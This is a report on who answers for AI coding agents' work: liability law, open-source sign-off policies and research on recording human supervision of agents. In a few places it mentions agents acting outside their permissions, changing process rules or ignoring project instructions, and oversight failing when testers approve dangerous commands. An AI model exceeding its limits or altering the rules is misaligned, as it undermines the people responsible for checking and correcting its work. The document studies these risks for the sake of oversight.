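From the approval alone, the director cannot tell whether the product owner examined 60 accounts or none. The fuller record shows that the product owner examined a sample of accounts that was not deliberately chosen to include partial refunds. The shop can then improve how it chooses accounts for the next trial run, instead of just telling everyone to be more careful.

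The line about limits could even prevent the damage. The database administrator, who has to approve the live run, would see that the product owner had examined only three groups. If the administrator knew that many customers had partial refunds, they could delay the script until someone had looked at a few of those accounts.

Farrag and Saber mention the objection that a compulsory record shows that somebody complied with a requirement, not that they exercised judgment. This is a real risk, since a busy person could paste the same sentences into every record. Including account numbers makes the record harder to fake because a colleague can open the same accounts and check whether the balances follow the rule. The agent can attach the trial results and fill in the script's version, but the product owner should write the judgment and its limits. Otherwise the record would show only what the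 agent expected the product owner to conclude.

The shop doesn't need this much detail for every change. An ordinary approval is enough for a spelling fix, but a script that alters customers' balances justifies ten minutes of writing. A customer may question a balance after GitHub's log entries have expired, so the shop should keep the fuller record as long as it keeps the invoices, and store it where the agent cannot edit it.

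## Who answers for the result under law, employers' rules and project policies

The shop's director knows that the product owner checked only 60 accounts before approving the balance correction. But the accounts department, the reviewer and the database administrator also contributed to the mistake over partial refunds, and the agent that misread the refunds came from another company. The director must decide who should explain what happened, whether anyone deserves blame, and who pays for the repair.

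### Three views of who should answer

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, hold the person who submits a change responsible for all of it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires that person to review all AI-generated code, comply with the kernel's licensing rules and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, treats AI as one more tool, like a compiler or a text editor. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he expects people to know what their code does, largely regardless of which tools they use.

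Others think responsibility should depend on how much control a person actually had. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), warns that people often blame the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure, even if that operator could have done little to prevent it. The director would then need to ask what each person knew, what they could have changed and how much time they had. A reviewer with 20 minutes and no access to customer records would be responsible only for problems they could have found by reading the code in that time.

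Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that producers should bear more of the responsibility. She objects that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. She favors strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm caused by a defect even if nobody can prove the producer was careless. Supporters of strict liability usually add that the producer profits from the product, can change its design and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers.

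### When nobody could have predicted the error

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that its maker could not predict and its operator cannot correct. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

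This argument only partly fits coding agents. Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning in use, whereas the model behind a coding agent usually stays the same between sessions. Still, neither the provider nor the shop could have predicted that the agent would write this script with this fault. But the shop could predict that *some* fault was likely, and it controlled how much harm a fault could do by choosing the accounts for the trial run, the size of the batches and how long to keep the backup. People can be responsible for precautions like these even if they didn't foresee the exact error.

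Some errors will get past every reasonable precaution. Suppose the product owner had examined hundreds of accounts of every kind and found nothing wrong, and the script had then failed because of an unknown fault in the database software. It would be hard to blame anybody at the shop, but somebody would still have to correct the balances, and the shop would still have to pay for the work. If the shop has assigned responsibility for repair and payment in advance, both can be handled even when nobody is to blame.

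### The person nearest the failure

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early explanations emphasized the operators' mistakes. The operators had relied on a light that seemed to show a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

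One respondent to the survey by Dorner and colleagues expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code partly to "avoid any [lawsuits]" against the company. A company with that motive needs a recorded approval more than a thorough check, so it has little reason to give the reviewer enough time. If a fault then gets through, the company can use the approval as evidence against the reviewer.

Investigators can avoid this by asking what made the mistake possible as well as who made it. After the AWS outage, Amazon blamed user error but also introduced mandatory peer review, which changed the conditions its engineers work under.

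### Why name one person at all

Defenders of a single human owner can reply that Elish's argument gives everyone an excuse. Everyone involved in the balance correction lacked some of the knowledge or access needed to prevent the mistake, so if a lack of control always excused people, nobody would answer for it. Nissenbaum calls this the problem of "many hands", and warns that people also use the computer as a scapegoat. A named owner can't wait for somebody else to act. A product owner who knows they will have to explain the new balances has good reason to ask which kinds of account are missing from the trial run.

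This reply is convincing when the shop names the owner before the work starts and lets that person refuse. An owner who is given 20 minutes for three hours of checking can then object before the script runs. The reply is much weaker if a manager finds the owner afterward by looking up who clicked "approve". If an owner asks for more time and the manager refuses, the manager should answer for that decision.

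The director can also ask separately who should explain, who deserves blame and who should pay. The product owner should explain the approval, because nobody else knows why they stopped at 60 accounts. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they had the time and information to do better. The shop pays for the repair either way, since employers normally bear the cost of honest mistakes at work. Each of the three views is most persuasive on a different one of these questions. Naming one person produces an explanation, looking at control makes blame fairer, and making organizations pay gives them a reason to invest in prevention.

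### What open-source projects require

Every proposed change to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line. A person who adds this line certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding it, because only a human can legally make the certification. An agent that finds and fixes a bug must report anything it could not build, test or reproduce, and a person must send the result.

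The submitter also has to understand the change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells people not to submit anything they cannot defend. Maintainers may reject such a patch without a detailed review. They may also demand extra tests, give a patch lower priority or ask the submitter to explain how it works. This lets maintainers send the work of checking back to the person who skipped it.

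Submitters are responsible for having the right to contribute their code, but this is hard to verify for AI-generated code, even with great care. LWN, a news site about Linux, notes that the copyright status of such code is unsettled and may take years of court cases to resolve. A model could also reproduce somebody else's code without the developer recognizing it. Developers who sign off on a patch therefore certify that they have the right to submit it, even though they cannot establish this by reading the patch.

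For several months, the kernel project also asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. The August 2026 version of *AI Coding Assistants* required an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted patches. On October 8, maintainers meeting in Prague agreed to drop it. Linux Stans reports that only about 10% of changes in one development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag, although one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that some contributors did not know about the requirement and others ignored it. By early November, the documentation no longer included the section on the tag.

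A reviewer can infer very little from a missing tag when few people use the tag. If half of those 18,533 changes had involved AI, about 7,400 of the 16,649 untagged changes (44%) would have been AI-assisted, so a reviewer who checked a patch less carefully because it had no tag would often be wrong.

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to removing the tag without a replacement. He argued that a rule tells people what the project expects, even if some break it, and feared that contributors would resist maintainers' questions about AI. Torvalds replied that the project would not make rules against using tools for particular jobs. Pinchart has a point that disclosure can help a reviewer decide where to look, although this tag did so poorly. Removing it does not change who answers for the patch, and the guidelines still ask contributors to describe their tools and, where practical,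 include their prompts.

"Understand your code" is also less precise than it sounds. Linux Stans describes a bug report about code that Torvalds found too obscure to follow. Torvalds used AI tools to make sense of it, and a test program then confirmed the reported bug and found three more dating back to 2013. A developer can therefore use AI to understand code, and in this case the test gave Torvalds a reason to believe the explanation besides how plausible it sounded.

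LLVM, a project that builds compilers and related tools, adopted a similar rule in its *AI Tool Use Policy* in early 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking others to do so, and they remain the accountable authors. The policy also prohibits agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, such as by posting review comments on their own. The project asks people not to use AI on issues set aside for newcomers, because those issues exist to help people learn. Gentoo, which produces a version of Linux, took a stricter approach in 2024 by banning AI-generated contributions. A ban spares reviewers the work only if contributors obey it, and the kernel's experience with its tag suggests that many might not.

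Policies like these assign responsibility clearly and protect reviewers' authority, but they do less to protect reviewers' time. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer for the kernel's memory management, gave up several of his areas because he could not handle the growing number of submissions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, he estimated that low-quality AI patches made up about half of what he saw. He had earlier complained of "1,000 slop submissions that 2 or 3 people have to do something with". Even a quick rejection takes time because someone must look at the patch first. His estimate is one person's impression, but the project still lost part of an experienced reviewer's work.

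### Sign-off rules in government and banking

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has a similar principle for its software teams. Its *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* makes whoever reviews and approves AI-generated work accountable for it. An agent may open a pull request, but a person keeps the authority to merge. The guidance advises against autonomous merging and deployment in most environments, and allows them only with formal governance and an executive's authorization. A change merged autonomously may have no reviewer, so the executive who authorized the arrangement is the obvious person to answer for it.

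Under the guidance, when a contractor writes the software, accountability runs through contracting officers, program managers and government technical leads instead of the contractor's individual developer. This can conflict with the principle that reviewers are accountable for the changes they approve. If a contractor's developer approves an agent's change that no government lead has seen, the principle makes the developer accountable, but the chain of responsibility leads to the government. To address this, the department says each program should specify in advance which approvals only government staff may give.

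The guidance also warns that review can become "compliance theater" if reviewers cannot keep up, and it recommends monitoring the ratio of review to output. It says that inspecting hundreds of AI-generated tests by eye does not provide meaningful assurance, and that teams shouldn't assume an experienced code reviewer will be good at reviewing AI output. So the department holds the approver accountable but also expects the program to make real review possible.

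Banks also answer to a regulator. According to Kang, a 2025 policy from the Bank of Thailand requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for functions such as approving loans, new accounts or transfers. Kang extends this requirement to agents writing the code for such functions, and argues that the bank remains responsible for live code whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Under Kang's proposed framework, the two stricter tiers require a record of the reviewer's identity and a signed authorization to deploy. The most lenient tier requires neither, so if one of its changes goes wrong, the bank is responsible but no individual approved the change. The bank could fill this gap by naming whoever classified the task as low-risk. Kang also proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers ask for changes, to detect people who have begun to approve everything. If a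 reviewer never spends more than 30 seconds on a change, assigning them fewer reviews may be more appropriate than warning them.

### EU product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

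The directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, including for their own use, or who has someone else make it and markets it under their own name. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. Suppose a company sells a home heating controller whose software a coding agent wrote. An update removes the temperature limit, and the controller starts a fire. The homeowner can claim from the company as the manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line, and whether or not a reviewer read it.

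The agent provider's liability is less certain. The provider manufactured the agent, but the fire started in the controller. The homeowner might argue that the generated code was a defective component and that the provider manufactured it. The controller company would probably say that it had bought a finished component, while the provider would say that it had supplied only a tool and that its customer chose what to build with it. The directive does not settle this for generated code. A contract can't limit liability to the injured person under the directive, so the caps in providers' terms would not bind the homeowner. They could still limit what the controller company recovers from the provider.

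The shop's customer who overpaid a cent cannot claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. The shop cannot use it to recover the cost of correcting its customer records either, because those are business data and only individuals can claim. The customer has to rely on the contract with the shop and on ordinary consumer law.

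### When the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act concern human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes credit scoring, recruitment and safety functions in critical infrastructure. The list has some exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. Writing code does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

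A coding agent could be involved in two main ways. First, it may help build a high-risk system. If a bank uses an agent to develop an AI model that scores loan applicants, the duties apply to the scoring model, not to the agent. Second, a company may use the agent itself for a purpose listed in the act. An electricity company that lets an agent operate a safety function of the grid would probably be using a high-risk system. The company might also take on the provider's duties, because under the act a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that used a coding platform to evaluate its developers' performance could also face these rules, even if the platform never acted on a live system.

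Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires an organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to Elish's view, because naming somebody who cannot intervene does not fulfill the organization's duty.

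These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they would not cover the shop's invoicing agent. But the shop can apply Article 26's test to its own assignments by asking whether the person has the competence, authority and support to do the job.

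### An assignment that fails

The shop's first plan made the reviewer responsible for checking the new balances, since the reviewer already had to approve the script. A rule that the approver answers for the whole change would lead to the same choice. The table compares what the check needs with what the reviewer has.

| | What the check needs | What the reviewer has |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to block the live run | Permission to block the merge |
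| Time | Nearly three hours | 20 minutes |
| Access | The trial results and the invoices behind them | The code and its tests |
| Knowledge | How a partly refunded order should affect a balance | How the code works |
| Substitute | Somebody who knows the accounts | Another developer with the same limits |

The time is based on two minutes for each of 80 accounts, 20 from each of four groups: discounts, full refunds, partial refunds and the largest changes. Reading the code more carefully would not help. Access to customer records would not be enough, because the reviewer would still not know what the refunds should be.

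### The completed table for the invoicing job

The shop gives that check to the product owner instead. The reviewer, the developer, the administrator and the on-call engineer answer to the head of engineering, while the product owner answers to the director. The shop should write a person's name next to each role in its own copy.

| Duty | Owner | Authority | Time | Access | Substitute | Answers to |
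|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** rounding code | Reviewer | Block the merge | 20 minutes | Branch, tests and a comparison of last month's invoices | Another developer who did not start the agent | Head of engineering |
| **Verification:** new balances | Product owner, with the accounts department | Block the live run | Three hours | Trial results and invoices, including partial refunds | None, so the script waits | Director |
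| **Verification:** no missing or extra accounts | Developer | Block the live run | 30 minutes | Counts from a query the agent did not write | Reviewer | Head of engineering |
| **Verification:** the command to run | Database administrator | Refuse the run | 15 minutes | Command, settings and hash of the approved script | None, so the script waits | Head of engineering |
| **Fallback:** rounding fix | Developer | Finish or abandon the branch | Starts the next working day | Branch, tests and session log | Reviewer, and somebody else then reviews | Head of engineering |
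| **Fallback:** balance script | Database administrator | Stop, finish or undo the run | At their desk for the 80-minute run | Script's record and permission to change balances | On-call engineer, who may only stop the script and delay statements | Head of engineering |
| **Recovery:** invoicing service | On-call engineer | Switch off the new rounding without asking | At once, ahead of other work | Feature flag and deployment controls | Next engineer on the rota | Head of engineering |
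| **Recovery:** balances | Database administrator | Stop corrections, delay statements and run an approved repair | Up to three days, ahead of other work | Customer records, script's record and tested backup | Outside database specialist, with access arranged in advance | Head of engineering |

The product owner still decides what the right balances are during a repair, so the outside specialist doesn't have to guess. The head of engineering and the director must supply the time and access listed in the table, and they answer for it if they don't. If the head of engineering gives the administrator another urgent project during the three days set aside for a repair, the administrator should report the conflict, and the head of engineering then answers for any delay.

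The administrator has three of the eight duties, so that person's absence is the biggest weakness in the plan. If the administrator is ill on the morning of the run, the shop can postpone it. But a repair may not be able to wait, so the specialist should practice restoring the backup before the script first runs.

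## Reporting delegation so that studies can be compared

A researcher who found the shop's rounding fix on GitHub would see an agent's branch, passing tests and an approval, but not that the product owner had worked out the expected invoices by hand or that the developer had been ready to take over. If the researcher labeled the change "agent-authored", it would be grouped with many others that people had supervised much more closely, or not at all.

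### What "AI-assisted" and "agent-authored" leave out

"AI-assisted" can describe work in which a developer accepted one suggested line or asked an agent for a whole feature. "Agent-authored" is narrower, but it usually means only that an agent opened the pull request or signed a commit. Researchers can't tell from either label who planned the change, who checked it, or whether someone had to step in partway through to fix it.

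Takerngsaksiri and colleagues classified the author of each commit in 3,940 merged pull requests by four agents. Every commit came from an agent in only 54.1% of the pull requests, and in 40% of those by Claude Code. The rest contained at least one commit that the classifier attributed to a person or to other automation. Some of those commits may have been unmarked work by the agent, so the true share of pull requests written entirely by agents could be higher. The study left out Codex, which rarely marks its commits. The labels also don't distinguish pull requests in which a person corrected a typo from those in which a person finished a job that the agent could not.

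Barnes and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "agentic". Researchers apply it to systems that give people very different ways to override the agent, which makes the systems hard to compare.

### What AIDev records

Many studies of coding agents use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests by five agents, collected up to June 22, 2025. Less than six weeks later, the dataset had doubled to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, the version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026).

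They identified the Codex and Cursor pull requests by branch names beginning with "codex/" or "cursor/", the Devin ones by an automated account, and the Claude Code ones by a line naming Claude as co-author. For Copilot, they checked both the branch name and the account.

For every pull request, AIDev records the title, description, agent, dates, repository and developer's account. For 33,596 pull requests in more popular repositories, it adds comments, reviews, commits, changed lines, linked issues and a timeline of events. A language model also labeled the purpose of each of these pull requests, such as fixing a bug. Researchers can use these data to study how quickly projects accept agents' changes, or which kinds they reject, but the history of a delegated task is incomplete.

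| Question | What the traces can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the change? | A branch name, an account or a co-author line | AI help that left no marker |
| Who planned it? | Sometimes a linked issue | Whether a person or the agent worked out the steps |
| Who checked it? | Submitted reviews and comments | Whether anyone read the code without commenting |
| Who rescued it? | Commits from different accounts | Corrections that a developer made by prompting the agent |
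| What happened afterward? | The merge and later changes to the code | Repairs made directly to customers' data |

The entry for planning contains especially little information. The 33,596 pull requests have only 4,923 recorded links to issues, so at least 85% have none. The tables also omit the conversation between the developer and the agent, where much of the planning and correcting takes place.

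### When a "human" change is partly an agent's

Studies that compare agents with people also need a sample of human changes. For the first version of AIDev, Li and colleagues took 6,628 pull requests from the same popular projects after excluding those they had attributed to the five agents. A pull request therefore counted as human if their searches had not linked it to an agent.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked 200 pull requests from AIDev's human sample and found visible evidence in 5.5% of them (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%) that an AI tool had written the code or the description. This kind of check will miss AI use when a developer runs an agent on their own computer and removes its signature.

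Hidden AI use makes the two groups look more alike than they are. If a share *c* of the "human" changes really came from agents, and those changes turn out like the marked ones, then:

measured gap = (1 − *c*) × true gap

With *c* at 5.5%, the measured gap is 94.5% of the true gap, which is a small error. If *c* were 40%, the measured gap would be only 60% of the true gap. Nobody knows the real value of *c*, because the missing cases left no trace.

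*Agentic Much?* (2026) searches more widely, using 196 rules based on authors, files, branches and labels to find traces of 63 agents. Its method still counts a commit as human if the developer has removed the evidence. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that such searches miss AI authors more often than AI reviewers. The major AI reviewers post under accounts their vendors control, so they are easy to find, while AI authors often leave only a line in a commit message, which can disappear when a team combines several commits into one. *Agent or Human?* (2026) advises researchers to treat the number of agent-labeled commits as a minimum. It also asks agent makers to record authorship when the commit is made, because researchers cannot recover a signature once it has been deleted.

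Researchers are also trying to identify agents from features of their work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests to tell five agents apart. Better detection would help correct the labels, but even a perfect detector would show only who or what wrote the code, not whether anybody had checked it.

### One tool with two failure rates

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes need repair when a developer supervises the work, and 6% when the agent works unattended. Two companies use the same agent for the same kinds of task, but one supervises it much more often.

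| Supervised | Unattended | Calculation | Changes that need a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6% | 4.8% |

The second company's rate is about 70% higher. A reader who knew only the two totals might blame the model or assume the second company had an older version. If that company later began to supervise 80% of its changes, its rate would fall to 2.8%, and the vendor could take credit for an improvement that came from supervision by the company's staff.

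Missing data can even make a better model look worse. Suppose 1.5% of a new model's supervised changes and 5% of its unattended ones need repairs, and both rates are lower than the old model's. Because the new model is better, developers let it work unattended more often, and 70% of its changes are unattended. Its overall repair rate is then 0.3 × 1.5% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 4%. The old model, with 80% of its changes supervised, has an overall rate of 2.8%.

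If both studies had recorded how much of the work people supervised, a reader could correct for the difference by assuming the same share of supervised work for each model. If people supervised half the changes, the old model's rate would be 4% and the new model's would be 3.25%.

The real mixes probably differ between agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) notes that maintainers give Copilot an issue to resolve, while Devin can explore a project and choose tasks through Slack or a website. A difference between the two agents' results in AIDev could therefore come from how people use them. Codex also accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests (about 65%) in the more detailed part of AIDev, so an average over all five agents' pull requests mostly reflects Codex.

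### What a researcher learns by watching

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), two researchers watched 13 developers use coding agents. Each developer had at least three years of professional experience and brought a real task. The developers worked for 45 minutes while explaining what they were doing, then answered questions for another 30. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers they found through AI-related projects on GitHub.

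All 13 developers kept some control over the work. Nine, working on familiar kinds of tasks, read every change the agent made. When they wanted something different, four edited the code themselves and five told the agent to do it. Three others, working outside their field, did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the running program. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent mainly to explain how the program fitted together.

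If these developers had all published their work, a dataset might have put most of it under the same label. Repository traces would probably show some of the manual edits, but not the corrections made by prompting, the refused packages, or how the developers divided up long plans. Two developers had plans with 70 or more steps but never let the agent carry out more than about six at a time.

Huang and colleagues conclude that professional developers control agents instead of trusting them blindly. Their observations support this for the developers they watched, but developers may be more careful when watched. The survey sought people interested in AI tools, and only 6% of those invited responded. Respondents reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time, on average, in their latest task. The study did not follow the code after the session, so it can't show whether reading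 every change led to fewer failures than testing the running program.

### What developers mean by working together

Ververs and colleagues kept 242 of 413 survey responses after removing those that were mostly incomplete, gave the same answer throughout or failed an attention check. They also analyzed 154 written answers about how people would like to work with an agent.

Comparing the 2026 survey with the four early adopters' writings from 2025 suggests that roles have shifted within about a year. The early adopters judged for themselves what information the agent needed and split the work into pieces small enough to review, whereas agent users in 2026 wanted to share both tasks with the agent. Answers also differed with experience of using agents. Among users, 66% of answers gave the agent most or all of the work of implementing and testing a change, compared with 21% among non-users.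 Respondents said who *should* do each task, so their answers may differ from what they do in practice.

Developers' preferences also depend on the task. Among agent users, 34% preferred close collaboration to dividing up the work when a change was familiar and easy to check, compared with 78% when it was unfamiliar and had subtle requirements. If researchers compare the results of the two styles without recording the task, close collaboration might appear to cause failures only because people use it for harder work.

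In their written answers, respondents used the word "collaboration" in different ways. Some meant doing one activity together, such as discussing a plan. Others meant a whole process in which the person and the agent did different parts separately. One respondent counted setting up guidelines and automatic checks for the agent as collaboration, while the researchers classified this as dividing the work. So a survey that asks developers whether they "collaborated" with an agent will group together quite different arrangements. It would be better to ask who wrote the plan and who changed the code.

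Ververs and colleagues used a coding agent to classify the written answers. They say the classification was good enough to discover what views exist but not to measure how common each one is.

### Measuring interventions

Observation is too slow to cover thousands of changes, so researchers also need measures that software can collect. Barnes and colleagues propose four groups of such measures for testing and deployment agents. The right-hand column gives a reason to be careful with each group.

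| Group | Proposed measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success of repairs | Share of failures fixed and time taken, within a fixed budget | The work reviewers did to make a fix acceptable |
| Effect on oversight | Rounds of revision, reviewer interventions and how often people override the agent | Problems that nobody was watching for |
| Stability | Faults that return and new ones that the agent causes | Faults that appear after the study ends |
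| Following policy | Actions outside the agent's limits, especially changes to the rules of the process | Limits that the team never wrote down |

Reporting the groups separately is useful because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. It might repair 90% of failed tests but need a reviewer to correct it three times for each repair. A study that reported only the first figure would leave out most of the human work.

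Counts of overrides are easy to misread. An agent with no overrides may have made no mistakes, or nobody may have been able to stop it. Even when somebody is watching, a low count may reflect inattention, as when paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. A study should therefore report how many times a person could have intervened as well as how many times they did, for example "no overrides in 400 reviewed actions" rather than just "no overrides".

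Software can already detect some policy violations. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues (2026) studied the files where projects keep instructions for coding agents, turned the instructions into automatic checks, and ran them on 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. The agents often followed the instructions, but how often depended on the agent and the type of instruction. This approach works best for rules that leave evidence in a commit, such as a required message format. If the shop tells its agent to ask before opening a customer's record, the commit won't show whether it asked.

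Barnes and colleagues have not tested their measures as a set. A team could start collecting most of them now, but nobody has shown which ones are worth the effort.

### A short reporting form

*Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* already rates a configuration together with its task and conditions. Studies also need to record the permissions, the owner of each duty, and what people actually did. The form below covers these in seven fields. The last column shows how the shop might fill it in for the rounding fix, using invented results.

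| Field | What to record | The shop's rounding fix |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Product, model version, important settings and date | The agent and its version, started by the developer and left to work |
| Task | Kind of work, rough size and how success was defined | Bug fix in one function, with five invoices calculated by hand |
| Conditions | Where the approved work begins and ends | Tested invoicing code, no discounts, no customer records |
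| Permissions | What the agent may read, change, approve or deploy, and whether it may alter the rules | Edit a branch, run tests and open a pull request |
| Owners of the duties | The role that checks, takes over and repairs | Reviewer, developer and on-call engineer |
| Actual interventions | Corrections by prompt or by hand, refused actions, takeovers, rule violations and time spent | Two corrections by prompt, one edit by hand, no takeover, 20 minutes of review |
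| Outcome | Whether the change was merged and deployed, and any repair within a stated period, including repairs to data | Deployed, with no repair in 90 days |

The form records assigned duties separately from actual interventions because either can be misleading alone. A reviewer assigned to check a change may approve it without reading it, and a colleague with no assigned duty may spot a fault and fix it. The form also needs different entries for "none", "not recorded" and "nobody was watching", because if researchers treat all three as zero, unattended work will appear to need the least help.

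A paper could publish a table with the number of changes and failures for each combination of task, permissions and supervision, rather than a form for every change. Readers could then compare two studies by weighting both sets of failure rates by the same mix of combinations, as in the example of the old and new models. The published version can identify people by role, without names.

Researchers in neighboring areas have proposed similar disclosures. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) uses 21 questions to examine how 146 papers report agentic coding tools and their results. Answering that many questions may be reasonable once per paper, but would be too much for each pull request.

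*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) offers a checklist for AI systems that do scientific research, and ties each item to a specific way a report can mislead. To prevent "hidden labor", the checklist requires a list of the points where people can intervene in the process. Of the 24 systems the paper examined, 88% disclosed these points, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records that would help reproduce a run. Because a list of intervention points doesn't show how often people used them, the shop's form has a separate field for actual interventions.

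### Keeping the cost down

If the form takes a developer three minutes per pull request, a team with 80 pull requests a day will spend four hours a day on it. Few teams would accept this to help researchers. The Linux kernel project asked for only a one-line tag, and most contributors who used AI apparently left it out.

Software should fill in as much of the form as possible. The agent's program already has the model version, its permissions and a list of refused actions, and the repository has the merge date. The developer could add the rest by answering two short questions about who worked out the plan and whether anybody had to take over. At 30 seconds per change, answering them would take the team 40 minutes a day.

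Teams can also complete the full form for a random sample of changes. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of unattended work to within about five percentage points. The sample has to be random because developers who pick their own examples may leave out the embarrassing ones.

Besides taking time to fill in, the form could harm developers if managers use it to rank employees. A developer who stepped in twice to correct an agent may look less capable than one who never checked its work. Developers would then have a reason to stop recording their interventions. The company should keep these entries out of performance reviews, and researchers should ask how the company uses them before relying on the data.

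### Categories that may not last

A standard form could also lock in today's categories too early. Roles changed between 2025 and 2026, and someone designing a form around the early adopters might have assumed that a person always splits up the work. New products can make a category outdated just as quickly. Farrag and Saber had to replace their first scale for classifying checks because of a single Cursor product.

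Recording events instead of interpretations is a better approach than waiting until practices settle down. Researchers can't recover details that nobody recorded, and the studies published in the meantime would remain hard to compare. "The developer rejected the agent's first plan and wrote another" will still make sense if researchers later abandon the word "supervised". Researchers can also use such records to calculate a LACG level, or a level on whatever scale replaces it.

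The form still needs a few fixed answers, because thousands of free-text responses are hard to tally. It should also have a version number and an "other" option with room for an explanation. If many people choose "other" for the same reason, the next version should add a category for it.

### Whether delegation predicts anything

All this work is justified for research only if the extra fields explain results that existing data cannot. Agreement between LACG's raters doesn't settle this. A suitable test would first predict which changes need a repair from the model, the task and the repository, then add the delegation data:

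log-odds of a repair = repository + model + task + **delegation**

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and using them lets a statistical model add up the influence of several factors. Researchers could fit the equation to changes made before a certain date, with and without the last term, and compare how well each version predicts the outcomes of later changes in the same repositories. If the delegation data don't improve the predictions, researchers can drop those fields, although the shop would still need to know who repairs its balances.

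Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a similar equation to compare pull requests within a repository, with the number of changed files as a rough measure of size. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. This might mean that work needing many interventions is more likely to fail, or only that hard tasks take more commits and cause more faults. AIDev cannot distinguish these explanations, but a record of the task and the interventions might.

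Even a successful prediction would not prove that supervision prevents failures. Teams may supervise the changes that worry them most, which could give supervised work a higher failure rate. People may also find more faults in the work they watch, so researchers need to look equally hard for failures in supervised and unsupervised work. To measure the effect of supervision, a team could take changes that would do little harm if they failed and randomly assign half of them to a supervising developer.

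Such an experiment is feasible if the effect is large. Researchers would need about 370 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 2% and 3%, they would need about 3,800 in each. A busy company could collect that many in a few months, but a small one would have to pool its records with others, which works only if they all record delegation the same way.
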